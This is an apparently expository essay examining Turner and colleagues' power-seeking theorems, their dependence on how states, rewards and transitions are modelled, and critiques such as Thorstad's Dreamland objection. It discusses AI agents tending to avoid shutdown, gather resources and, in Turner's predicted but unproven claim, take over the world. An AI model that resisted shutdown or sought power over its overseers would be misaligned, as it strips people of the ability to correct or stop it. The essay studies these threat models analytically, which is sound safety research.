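POWER_D(s, γ) ≥_most POWER_D(s′, γ)

In other words, a state with more options has more POWER for most permutations of any bounded goal distribution. The proposition doesn't apply to H and A in the ten-outcome example, because an agent at A can only stay there forever, and H has no loop that would let an agent do the same. If H had a loop, the proposition would apply, by swapping A and H. The conclusion is true even without the loop, since the best of nine outcomes beats a single outcome in most permutations, so the proposition's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

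Proposition 6.9 compares two actions a and a′ at the same state s. Suppose that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most permutations. If the agent also has no other way to get from s to the states that follow a and a′, then for every γ from 0 to 1

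P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ)

where P_D(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal at s. Here too, the ten-outcome example qualifies only if the agent can stay at H.

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, so Theorem 6.13 drops the requirement about timing and considers only the long run. A recurrent state distribution (RSD) lists the fraction of time a policy spends in each state in the limit of infinitely many steps. From S there are ten of these, one for each outcome. An average-optimal policy maximizes reward per step in the long run, so rewards that it collects only on the way make no difference. Let X and X′ be two sets of RSDs available from s. If X contains a copy of X′, and none of the other RSDs that could be strictly best uses the same states, then

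P_D(X, average) ≥_most P_D(X′, average)

where P_D(X, average) is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in X. The original ten-outcome example satisfies this without any loop, with the nine outcomes behind H as X and A as X′.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x where the agent can stay forever. If it could also stay forever in some other reachable state, then

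P_D(every RSD except e_x, average) ≥_most P_D(e_x, average)

For most permutations, then, the agent does not end up in x. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, modeled as a single final state, and to the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. The corollary applies equally to B4 and A, because any one outcome is outnumbered by the other nine.

In each of the four results, if the larger side also has something useful that the copy leaves out, the inequality holds only in the stated direction. For Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, this also requires γ to be strictly between 0 and 1.

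### Swapping the rewards

The example illustrates the idea behind the proof. If a reward function assigns twelve different numbers to the twelve states and gives A the highest number of any outcome, a patient agent goes to A. Swapping the numbers of A and B1 gives B1 the highest number of any outcome, so the agent goes through H instead. Different reward functions stay different after this swap, because repeating it recovers the original. Every permutation of the numbers that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours H, so those that favour A can't be in the majority.

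The 2021 theorem guarantees only this much, but we can show more in this example. We could also have swapped A with any of B2 to B9. The nine resulting reward functions all favour H, and each has its highest outcome in a different place, so none is counted twice. That makes nine permutations in favour of H for each one in favour of A, which matches the 90% found earlier, but this argument doesn't assume uniform rewards.

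The count can also hide the fact that the original goal distribution favours A. Suppose that H does have a loop, γ is 0.5, the ten outcomes have independent uniform rewards, and S and H always have reward 0. As before, only 45% of goals lead through H. Proposition 6.9 still applies, so most permutations of this goal distribution must favour H. There are 66 permutations, one for each pair of states that could have the two zeros. H is more likely to be optimal in 56 of them. A is more likely to be optimal in the other 10, where one zero is on H and the other is not on A, and the original distribution is one of these.

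The exceptions matter for instrumental convergence because in all 10 the hub is worthless in itself, which is what people usually have in mind when they call something a mere means. Many of the 56 favour H partly because they give the hub a reward of its own. The discrepancy disappears for patient agents, since the reward at H hardly matters if they only pass through.

### Agents that do not optimize

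Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, observed that the swapping argument needs only a decision procedure that responds to the swap, not an optimal agent. They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its parameters make it favour the first set, some permutation of the parameters makes it favour the second. The parameters can be a reward function or something else.

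If n different permutations do this and no two ever produce the same result, then by their Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many parameter settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. In their Pac-Man illustration, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 assigned in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six orders, and a piece of fruit does in the other four. The ten-outcome example applies the same argument with nine swaps, so n = 9.

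*The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, an earlier blog post about this result, applies it to larger environments. If there are trillions of things to do while alive and hardly any after death, nearly all permutations of any reward function favour survival. But this proportion depends on how finely the environment model divides up the things to do, since splitting one outcome into several adds more possible swaps.

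A procedure that always takes the same action is not retargetable, while one that picks an outcome at random is trivially retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli consider a more interesting case, a procedure that learns to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player can take five actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. The algorithm tries out actions and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. It chooses one of the other four actions under at least four times as many permutations of the rewards as it chooses the ladder.

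The result is different if we ask whether the player leaves the first room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to get out, so no rearrangement of the rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can reach the neighbouring rooms will leave if a sword in one of them is worth more than the key in the first room, and swapping those two values redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so show stronger tendencies of this kind. Their theorem doesn't assume optimality, but it requires that changing the parameters changes the behaviour in the right way, and someone has to check that for a real training process.

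### Detours and destinations

Theorem 6.13 and its corollary concern where agents end up, not the states they pass through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room. For most reward functions it won't stay there, but it may well cross that spot on its way somewhere else. In the ten-outcome example, the theorem implies that most patient agents end up among B1 to B9. To conclude that they visit H, we also need to know that H is a bottleneck for all nine. If a second crossroads leads to the same outcomes, most patient agents still end up among B1 to B9, but we can't tell from the theorem which crossroads they use.

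The state with more POWER is also not always the one that more goals lead through. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small graph in which an agent can go to a state that gives access to three final possibilities or to one that gives access to only two of them. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet going to the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going to the second with probability 2/3. The choice is like one between a train straight to a junction that serves two cities and a bus to a village that serves a third city and also connects to the junction. The village has more POWER because all three cities can be reached from it, but two out of three travellers want a city on the junction's side and have no reason to go through the village.

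In the same paper, Turner and colleagues explain that POWER is based on the mean of optimal value, while the probability that an action is optimal is closer to a median. Suppose there are three equally likely goals. One state has optimal values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 for them, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The second state has a much higher average, but the first is better for two of the three goals.

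The accompanying blog post gives another counterexample, in which one move leads to a dead end and the other leaves the agent with a further choice. When high rewards are common and low ones rare, the dead end is optimal about 91% of the time at one discount rate. An agent that stays in one state gets the same reward at every step, while an agent that moves through several gets something closer to their average, which is less likely to be extremely high.

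POWER and the count of goals agree at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road. At a fork, two actions lead to separate sets of long-run possibilities, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal for average reward. S is a fork because A and H have no outcomes in common. Turner and colleagues think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The traveller is not at a fork, since the village and the junction lead to some of the same cities.

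The claim that most people associate with this work, that AI systems will gather resources, is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies "tend to seek power by accumulating resources", to the detriment of other agents. They do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further and predicts, but does not prove, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

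Proving the conjecture for money with Proposition 6.6 would require pairing each situation of a poorer agent with one of a richer agent, and showing that the richer agent can match each move as the poorer one makes it. This is plausible if the richer agent can leave its fortune unspent without changing anything else. It is harder to show if the fortune attracts thieves or disqualifies its owner from a scholarship.

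## How merging or splitting states changes the result

The 90% figure in the ten-outcome example depends on counting A as one outcome. If A is staying in one's home town, we could just as well divide it into 100 outcomes, A1 to A100, one for each flat to rent there, without changing anything about the town. But if all 109 outcomes now have independent uniform rewards, and the agent is patient enough to ignore delay, each is equally likely to be the best. The best one lies behind H with probability 9/109, or about 8%, so for most goals the agent now bypasses the hub.

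Merging states changes the figure too. If the model has a single outcome, "living elsewhere", in place of B1 to B9, only two outcomes remain and 50% of goals lead through H. In general, if m outcomes are available directly and n through the hub, the share is n/(m + n).

| Environment model | Directly available | Behind H | Goals that lead through H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| A split into 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
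| A split into 100 | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| A split into 100, but every goal values them alike | 100 | 9 | 90% |
| B1 to B9 merged into one | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each of B1 to B9 split into 10 | 1 | 90 | 98.9% |
| A split into 100, but chance picks the variant | 100 | 9 | 99.8% |

The last row shows that a split adds options only if the agent can choose among the variants. If the town assigns flats by lottery, an agent that goes to A can expect the average of the 100 rewards, which is nearly always close to 0.5. If the agent could choose, it would get the best of them, which averages about 0.99. The best of the nine outcomes behind H is nearly always above 0.5, so splitting A by lottery lowers the share of goals for which A is the best choice from 10% to about 0.2%.

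Splitting also increases the effect of delay. If the agent can choose its flat, it goes through H only when all 100 flats are worth less than γM, where M is the best reward behind H. The share of goals that lead through H is then γ¹⁰⁰ × 9/109. With γ = 0.99, this is 3%, compared with 89% in the original model.

POWER changes in the same way. If A becomes an entrance with arrows to the 100 flats, its POWER rises from 0.5 to 100/101, above H's 0.9. Merging B1 to B9 lowers H's POWER to 0.5.

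Bottlenecks are less sensitive. Every path to B1 still passes through H, however finely someone divides A. But splitting H itself can remove the bottleneck. If the model treats savings at two different banks as separate states, neither is a bottleneck, although the agent still has to pass through one of them.

### Choosing the states means choosing the goals

Each of these figures depends on a list of outcomes and an assumption about the rewards each goal assigns to them. The 8% figure assumes that someone's opinion of one flat is unrelated to their opinion of the flat next door. If each goal assigns the same reward to all 100 flats, the share returns to 90%.

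This can be roughly true even if goals don't ignore the flats completely. Suppose the reward for living in a flat is the reward for living in the town, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.01 for the particular flat. At least 89% of goals still lead through H, even with a million flats, because the best flat adds no more than 0.01. Most goals also lead through H if fewer than about 49% of them give the 100 flats unrelated rewards and the rest give every flat the same reward.

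Changing the reward distribution also gives the 8% figure, without splitting any states. If the original ten outcomes stay the same but the reward of A is the highest of 100 uniform draws, and so usually close to 1, patient agents choose the hub exactly as often as in the split model. Choosing the states is therefore also a choice of goal distribution, and a uniform distribution is only as neutral as the list of states it covers. The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of probability with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided.

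Splitting states also affects the theorems of Turner and colleagues, even though they hold for any goal distribution, because they count permutations of the rewards of the model's states. For example, a goal might give reward 1 to B1 and 0 to everything else. Moving the 1 to each possible outcome gives ten versions of this goal in the original model, nine of which favour H. In the split model it gives 109 versions, and still only nine favour H. An agent with the actual goal goes through H in both models, and only the other goals that the theorem compares with it change.

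### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this sensitivity to object to the argument that most agents would resist shutdown. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can go left into one room, right into another, or shut down. In the right-hand room, the agent passes through an entrance to one of two states, and can then stay there or switch between the two forever. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of its two states and has to leave and come back. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. By the theorem about preserving options, going right is optimal at least as often as going left under most permutations, and going left at least as often as shutting down.

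Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of states that the agent can never leave but can move between in a single step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room, so the same theorem now favours going there. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them, because one matches the entrance of the right-hand room and the other two match the states behind it. If Dreamland has 100 states and rewards are independent and uniform, a patient agent goes to Dreamland under at least 96% of goals, since there are only four states elsewhere where it could spend the long run.

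A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad replies that designers could then easily remove the threat by giving artificial agents a Dreamland and teaching them about it. He thinks an argument for existential risk has to be based on a threat that is harder to remove.

The fix would probably not work on useful agents. Dreamland attracts 96% of goals only because goals spread evenly over the states usually have their highest reward somewhere inside it. Someone who trains a robot to deliver parcels rewards it for delivered parcels, and there are none in Dreamland. A robot that had learned this goal would have as much reason to stay out of Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. The designer could add a large reward inside Dreamland, but then the robot would go there instead of delivering parcels. This argument supports the concern that agents would avoid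 shutdown, but it relies on the goals that designers actually train rather than on the count of all possible goals.

The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are substantially similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he argues that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If 100 ways of counting sheep deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is drawn as one state.

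He is right that counting the points in a drawing proves nothing about shutdown. The defender can still count, but must first give a reason to merge some states and not others. One possible reason is that most goals anyone would train concern the world outside the agent. Every state in Dreamland leaves that world the same, while delivering a parcel to one address changes it differently from delivering it to another. But the defender then has to merge states on both sides, because whether a working robot keeps to the left or the right of a corridor also makes no difference to most such goals. How many outcomes remain on each side after merging is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't help answer.

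Drawing shutdown as a single state already merges different states, because the world can continue in different ways after someone switches a robot off. The robot can no longer choose among these states, so they are more like the outcomes of the lottery for flats than like options. Before shutdown, though, it can influence which one occurs, for example by delivering the last parcel. A model with one shutdown state leaves out this influence, which matters because an agent has the least reason to resist shutdown when it can finish its goal first.

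Thorstad introduced Dreamland in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he distinguishes two ways to read a claim about most permutations. If the claim is about a particular agent, it is irrelevant to behaviour, because the agent acts on its own goals and whatever uncertainty it has about them. The claim could instead be about designers, implying that they could easily have produced one of the permuted goals by mistake, but that needs a separate argument.

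Thorstad's later paper gives an example in which he could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). If helping and robbing are the only options, half of all permutations of his values favour crime. With all four options, three quarters do. But listing more crimes doesn't make him more dangerous. He argues that the same is true of an agent that values shutting itself down above a long list of ways to harm people. The example shows that artificial agents' chance of having bad values depends on how they acquire values, which a count of permutations leaves out. It doesn't show that their values will be good.

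### Hidden states in Pac-Man

In the blog post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner denies that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling decisions. He is responding to the objection, which he says he once shared, that a final state in one of his earlier diagrams might be a million different states that look alike to us. His example is Pac-Man, where most goals make a patient agent avoid the final "game over" state, which the player enters when a ghost catches them on their last life. He says it is false that this state could equally well be "5 googolplex" different ones (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and that anyone can check this.

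Turner's reason is that engineers who build a learning agent have to choose its encoding, which is what it receives as input, such as an image of the screen, and what signals it can send. The game's program then determines what the agent sees after each action. If what it sees next depends only on the present input and the chosen action, the possible inputs are the states, and a critic can't add more. Saying that game over is 5 googolplex states means that the agent could receive that many different inputs there, and that somebody could in principle write reward functions that tell them apart. Turner accepts that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately, because dying would give it so many choices.

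In his version of the game, the game-over screen shows the final positions on the board, so there are many game-over states. This doesn't help the critics much, because dying immediately leads to only one of them, and the agent has to stay alive for a while to reach most of the others.

A commenter named Adam agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his argument. If the encoding fixes the states, he wrote, "that just means the subjectivity comes from the choice of the interface". He proposed a Pac-Man model with only three states: the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction then leads to one outcome, so surviving is no more power-seeking than dying. Adam didn't think anyone would build this agent. A model needs few enough states to be manageable but enough for an agent to play well, and he expected the same actions to count as power-seeking under most reasonable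 compromises.

Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict what future agents will do, someone can consider the environment, the encodings that engineers might supply, and the goals they would probably assign with each encoding, and then apply the theory. Once they have stated their beliefs about all of these, no arbitrary choice remains. Turner finds it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but he says he isn't claiming this.

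This seems to settle the matter for an existing agent, at least if its inputs capture the complete situation. Results about hubs remain just as fragile, though, because encodings can differ in ways that have nothing to do with power. Suppose a household robot can leave any of 100 pictures on its display when it powers down. If its input includes the display, it has 100 powered-down states. Otherwise it has one. With nine other outcomes behind a hub, as in the ten-outcome example, 8% of goals lead through the hub in the first case and 90% in the second. Yet no engineer would expect the robot to start trying to power down just because someone connected its display to its input. The encoding limits which differences a goal can depend on, but an agent's goals may ignore most of those differences.

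Turner makes a similar point later in the discussion, in response to another commenter's proposed model whose states also contain a log of every action the agent has taken. Turner says that carrying the original goal distribution over to this larger model gives the same results as before, because none of its reward functions depends on the log. A new uniform distribution over the larger set of states gives different results, because nearly all of its reward functions depend on the log. He still expects instrumental convergence in practice, since the goals people want to give agents are far more structured than randomly selected preferences over logs. That is reasonable, but it means the prediction depends on the structure of those goals as much as on the environment.

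### Tests for safe merging

Computer scientists had already worked out when it is safe to merge states, because smaller models are easier to solve. The strictest standard test is bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig adapted to Markov decision processes in work published in 2003. It divides the states into groups and requires two things of any two states in the same group:

1. They have the same reward.
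2. For every action, they have the same total probability of moving into each group.

If both conditions hold throughout, an agent can plan as though each group were a single state, and its best plan will also be best in the original model.

For example, the model with 100 flats has 111 states. Suppose a goal gives reward 0.8 to each flat, 1 to B1, and 0 to everything else. The flats all have the same reward, and an agent in any of them stays there whatever it does, so they meet both conditions for sharing a group. So do B2 to B9. H and the start both have reward 0, but they can't share a group, because the agent can move straight to B1 from H but not from the start. The merged model therefore has five states: the start, H, B1, one for all the flats, and one for B2 to B9. With γ = 0.9, the agent can get a total of 7.2 from the flats or 8.1 from B1, the same as in the 111-state model.

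Suppose that flat A37 has a sea view and a reward of 0.95, so it no longer meets the first condition. If someone merges it with the others anyway and uses the average reward, 0.8015, the flats appear to be worth about 7.2, and the agent goes through H, which is worth 8.1. In the full model, going straight to A37 is worth 8.55, so the agent would do better to avoid the hub.

We can't use bisimulation to decide which states to merge until we know the goals. An environment model without rewards gives us no way to apply the first condition, that merged states have the same rewards. If we drop that condition and the same actions are available in every state, the whole model can be merged into one group, because every action leads back into the group. So we can't find the "real" number of outcomes from the graph alone.

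Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ordered five tests for merging states from strictest to loosest, starting with bisimulation. Each test permits every merger that the stricter ones permit, and possibly more.

| What two states must share before merging | Is the best plan in the merged model always best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of moving into each group (bisimulation) | Yes |
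| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action when the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| A best action and its value | Yes |
| A best action | No |

The looser tests save more work because they keep only what matters for a particular goal, but this can remove a hub from the model. For example, suppose an agent acts by pressing numbered buttons, and button 2 leads from the start to H and from H to B1. If the goal is only to reach B1, button 2 is the best action in both states, so the last test allows a modeller to merge them. Pressing button 2 in the merged state still gets the agent to B1, but the model no longer shows H as a separate state. The same merger would be a mistake if the goal were B5, because the agent would need to press button 5 at H.

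A model for studying hubs can therefore merge states only when the merger is safe for every goal under consideration. If rewards are independent and uniform, two outcomes almost never have exactly the same reward, so no merger of outcomes is safe. Using such a distribution assumes that every distinction the model makes between outcomes affects reward, whether or not the modeller had a reason for making it.

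### Rewards that depend on a few features

Turner has also examined goals that ignore most of these distinctions. In practice, people reward agents for things they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, touchdowns in football, or a solved Rubik's cube. Most permutations of such a reward function are goals nobody would specify, because they assign high and low rewards to different arrangements of the board without following a simple rule. He therefore supposes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and permutes the weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

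Merging states by their features can strengthen the result. In one small grid, an agent can go left to a triangle or a blank square, or right to a circle, a star or a blank square. If each square can have its own reward, the earlier theorems guarantee only that going right is optimal for at least half of the permutations of the reward. If the reward depends only on the shape, going right is optimal for at least two thirds of them, because two of the three shapes are on the right and blank squares don't count.

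Other features weaken the guarantee. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", it falls to one permutation for survival against one for death, even if counting individual states would have given 1,000 to 1. A feature can also group outcomes on opposite sides of a choice. In the ten-outcome example, suppose that goals depend only on the country where the agent ends up, and that A, B1, B2 and B3 are in its home country while B4 to B9 are abroad. For half of goals, the agent then has to go through the hub, H, to get abroad. For the other half, A is as good as B1, B2 or B3, so even a slightly impatient agent goes to A. The share of goals that lead through H falls from 90% to 50%, although going through H has no disadvantage for any goal except the delay.

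The symmetry that the proofs need sometimes disappears. In another of Turner's grids, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Going left leads to the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left. Swapping the weights leaves both negative, so no permutation of that goal favours going right, even though the two sides look like mirror images.

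The swapping argument still works for goals that people might plausibly specify if, whenever such a goal favours the smaller set of outcomes, each swap turns it into another plausible goal that favours the larger set. A swap that produces an absurd goal no longer counts. This restriction is sensible, but someone has to decide which goals are plausible before applying the theorem.

Turner reasons about how the idea applies to two video games, without running experiments. He imagines rewarding a StarCraft II agent for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent should learn to gather as much of it as possible. If all the weights are negative, the agent should learn to throw its resources away and then be indifferent to losing. One reader objected that an agent with a huge starting stock might first cripple its opponent so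 that it could get rid of everything without interference. Turner accepted that this could happen in some games, but not with StarCraft's usual small starting stock.

The StarCraft case is weak evidence for instrumental convergence because the reward is for the resources themselves. Turner's Minecraft case is better in this respect because survival earns nothing directly. The reward depends only on how much iron ore and coal is in chests near the starting point after two in-game days. Turner argues that if the reward gives positive weight to either material and the training works well enough, agents will tend to stay alive.

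He has since added a warning to this analysis, because it treats reward functions as if they were the agent's goals. He now thinks reward mainly determines how training changes a network, and the trained network may pursue something else. If so, someone could know every feature in a reward function and still not know which states the trained agent treats as the same.

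## How the connections between states change the result

The result depends on the arrows between states, even when the list of states stays the same. In the ten-outcome example, a patient agent goes through the hub, H, for 90% of goals, because H is the only route from the start, S, to outcomes B1 to B9. Deleting the arrow from S to A would raise that figure to 100%, and other changes can lower it to zero. In the calculations below, each outcome's reward is an independent draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other states have reward 0 unless stated otherwise.

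### Ways around the hub

Suppose we add an arrow from S straight to B1. If H is having savings and B1 is studying abroad, the new arrow could be a full scholarship. H still leads to nine outcomes and still has a POWER of 0.9, but an agent that wants B1 no longer needs to go through H.

If k of the nine outcomes have a direct arrow from S, H is a bottleneck only for the other 9 − k. All ten outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so a patient agent needs H for (9 − k)/10 of goals. An impatient agent needs it for a smaller share, γᵏ⁺¹ × (9 − k)/10, because each new arrow puts another outcome one step closer than anything behind H.

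| Outcomes with a direct arrow from S | Outcomes H is a bottleneck for | Goals that need H, patient agent | Goals that need H, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 8 | 80% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 60% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 21.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Removing arrows from H has much less effect. If H loses its arrows to five outcomes and nothing replaces them, the agent can still reach A and four outcomes behind H, so 80% of goals lead through H. H's POWER falls to 0.8. If those five outcomes get direct arrows from S instead, only 40% of goals lead through H, yet its POWER stays at 0.9. A state's POWER is therefore a poor guide to how many agents need to pass through it.

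The direct arrows don't affect Theorem 6.13, which is only about where patient agents end up, but they do matter for results about which action is optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues prove a lemma about "state bottlenecks", which compares two actions at a state the agent may reach later. They assume that the agent can reach whatever follows those actions only by taking one of them at that state.

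The earlier swapping argument shows why such an assumption is useful. Once B1 has a direct arrow, swapping the rewards of A and B1 sends a patient agent straight to B1 instead of through H. If k of the nine outcomes behind H have direct arrows, only 9 − k of the nine possible swaps with A still send the agent through H.

### When the way to the hub can fail

Now suppose an agent that sets out for H arrives with probability p, and otherwise gets stuck in an extra state, a dead end with reward 0. If M is the highest reward behind H, setting out is worth pM per step to a patient agent, so it prefers A whenever A's reward is higher than pM. M averages 0.9, so the share of goals that favour H is 0.9p. This share is 45% when p = 0.5, and it is below half whenever p is less than 5/9, or about 56%.

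H's POWER is still 0.9, but this time the risk affects which action counts as more power-seeking, because that depends on the average POWER of the states each action leads to. The average is 0.9p for setting out for H, because the dead end has no POWER, and 0.5 for going to A. Setting out for H therefore stops being the more power-seeking action when p falls to 5/9, which is also when it stops being the better choice for most goals.

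The agent's situation after a failed attempt matters as much as the chance of failure. If failure takes the agent to A instead of a dead end, a patient agent loses nothing by trying, and 90% of goals favour H for any positive p. If failure takes it back to S, it can try again and loses only time. The share of goals that favour H is then 0.9γp/(1 − γ + γp). With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is 88%, compared with 45% when failure is final. An entrance exam that candidates can retake every month is a bit like this, while a dangerous sea crossing is more like the case where failure is final.

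This kind of randomness can stop the theorems from applying. If p is 0.999 and failure is final, H is the better choice for 89.9% of goals, but Theorem 6.13 no longer applies. It requires the possibilities behind H to contain a copy of staying at A forever. Staying at A means ending up in one particular state with certainty, whereas every plan that goes through H now has a 0.1% chance of ending in the dead end, so none is an exact copy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy, and they hope later work will cover sets of possibilities that are "almost similar".

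### Hubs that the agent can return to

Going to A rules out nine outcomes because the agent can't leave. Suppose we add arrows from A to H and from H to A, while still letting the agent stay at A. H has 0.4 more POWER than A in the original graph, but only about 0.008 more with the new arrows and γ = 0.99. An agent that goes to A by mistake can still reach B1 to B9, and doing so takes only one more step from A than from H.

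This is an example of the earlier bound for two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty, which is Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues. If the states are s and s′, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose that s has more POWER. An agent at s′ can start by moving to s. At worst, it gets the lowest possible reward, b, for that one step, which has a weight of 1 − γ in the average. After that it is as well off as an agent that started at s, so

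POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γPOWER(s)

The difference between the two is therefore at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s) − b). POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward, c, which gives the bound in the proposition. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01.

Repeating this argument for each step extends it to longer trips. If returning to s takes d steps, the loss from being away from s is at most (c − b)(1 − γᵈ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 0.10 for ten steps and 0.39 for fifty, which is close to the whole difference between H and A in the original graph.

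A patient agent has little reason to guard a hub if it can always return to it quickly, but it may still need to use the hub. H is a bottleneck for B1 to B9 whether or not the agent can return from A, and 90% of patient agents' goals still lead through it.

The bound is higher if the agent might not be able to return, for example because the library could close for good. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent gets permanently stuck somewhere worthless on its way back, the bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. When other agents can block a road or change a lock, an agent can rarely be certain of getting back, so it has more reason to stay at a hub once it is there.

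Hubs matter most when the agent is about to do something it can't undo. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a room with a vase in it. The robot can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one, and Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. Goals that don't depend on the vase don't contribute to this tendency.

In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a user called ofer pointed out a related problem. Suppose H has a loop, so the agent can stay there, and H's reward is also a random draw. The agent keeps the most POWER by staying at H forever, because every other move is final. But H is the best place to stay for only one goal in ten, so 90% of patient agents leave immediately. Turner agreed that this can happen and said that a broader claim in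 an earlier version of the paper was poorly worded.

### The blog that nobody reads

The earlier model with a log of every action came from the same commenter. He had first made the point with the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, where the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Going to the library and then the gym might otherwise lead to the same state as doing the reverse, but with the blog these are different states because the entries are in a different order. Paths that used to meet no longer do, so the graph becomes a tree, with exactly one path from the start to each state.

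In a tree, every state is a bottleneck for everything that comes after it. If a second crossroads, K, leads to the same nine outcomes as H, then H is normally not a bottleneck for any of them. But if the state includes the agent's history, reaching B1 through H and reaching B1 through K are different outcomes. There are then nineteen outcomes in total, and H is a bottleneck for nine of them, although the agent can go to the same places as before.

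No move in the tree can be reversed either. The student can walk back to the library, but can't return to a state in which the blog had fewer entries. Proposition 5.5 therefore doesn't apply to the student's choices, even if the student can always move freely around campus.

States in a tree can differ in POWER even if they all have the same number of arrows, apart from final states with loops, and their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a tree has a start, two middle states, and two final states after each middle state. For a very patient agent with uniform rewards, the start has a POWER of 4/5, since the agent can choose the best of four final states. The middle states each have 2/3, and the final states each have 1/2. States at the same level have equal POWER because the possibilities ahead of them have the same structure. According to ofer, the blog turns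 the graph into a tree of this kind, and all its states have equal POWER under the same assumption about rewards, but in this example that is true only of states at the same level.

The claim is true only for states at the same depth. It would be true for all states if the blog went on forever, because every state would have the same infinite tree ahead of it. But the theorems of Turner and colleagues cover only models with finitely many states.

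This correction doesn't weaken the argument much. An agent chooses between next states, which in this tree are all at the same depth and have equal POWER. So no action is more power-seeking than another, and each is equally likely to be optimal.

Recording the agent's button presses in the state can also change the 90% figure. Suppose the agent in the ten-outcome example always has nine buttons, and the state records every press until the record is full, including presses that do nothing else. Every press at S then leads to an equally large tree. If eight buttons at S lead to H and one leads to A, 8/9 of goals, or 89%, lead through H. If one button leads to H and eight lead to A, only 11% do. Without the record, the figure for a patient agent is 90% in both cases, because the number of buttons that do the same thing doesn't matter.

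According to Turner, convergence disappears for most goals in such a model because a record of actions makes it very easy to reward any behaviour. We can get an agent to perform any sequence of actions by giving it reward 1 if the record begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. He invited ofer to try the same in Pac-Man without a record, by writing a reward function that makes a patient agent start by circling the level counterclockwise. Such reward functions exist, but they seem harder to write.

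He also thought the record was artificial, because it would keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent was destroyed. As a more natural example, ofer suggested a robot in a room with a security camera, where the recording is part of the state. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can't affect the recording, so the usual argument for survival still applies.

That seems right about the camera, but ofer also made a more general point that is harder to answer. If an environment is deterministic and its laws can be run backwards, a complete description of the present reveals the agent's past actions, except where different actions have the same effect. A detailed enough model of the world might therefore contain a record of those actions even if nobody deliberately adds one.

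### The chatbot that can always keep typing

Another of ofer's examples was a chatbot that works as a salesperson. The state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written so far. If this includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window, the chatbot always has the same number of messages to choose from, and the graph is again a tree with equal branches. Turner agreed, but he didn't see this as a problem for his theory, because there "aren't any robustly instrumental goals in this setting". ("Robustly instrumental" was his earlier term for convergently instrumental.)

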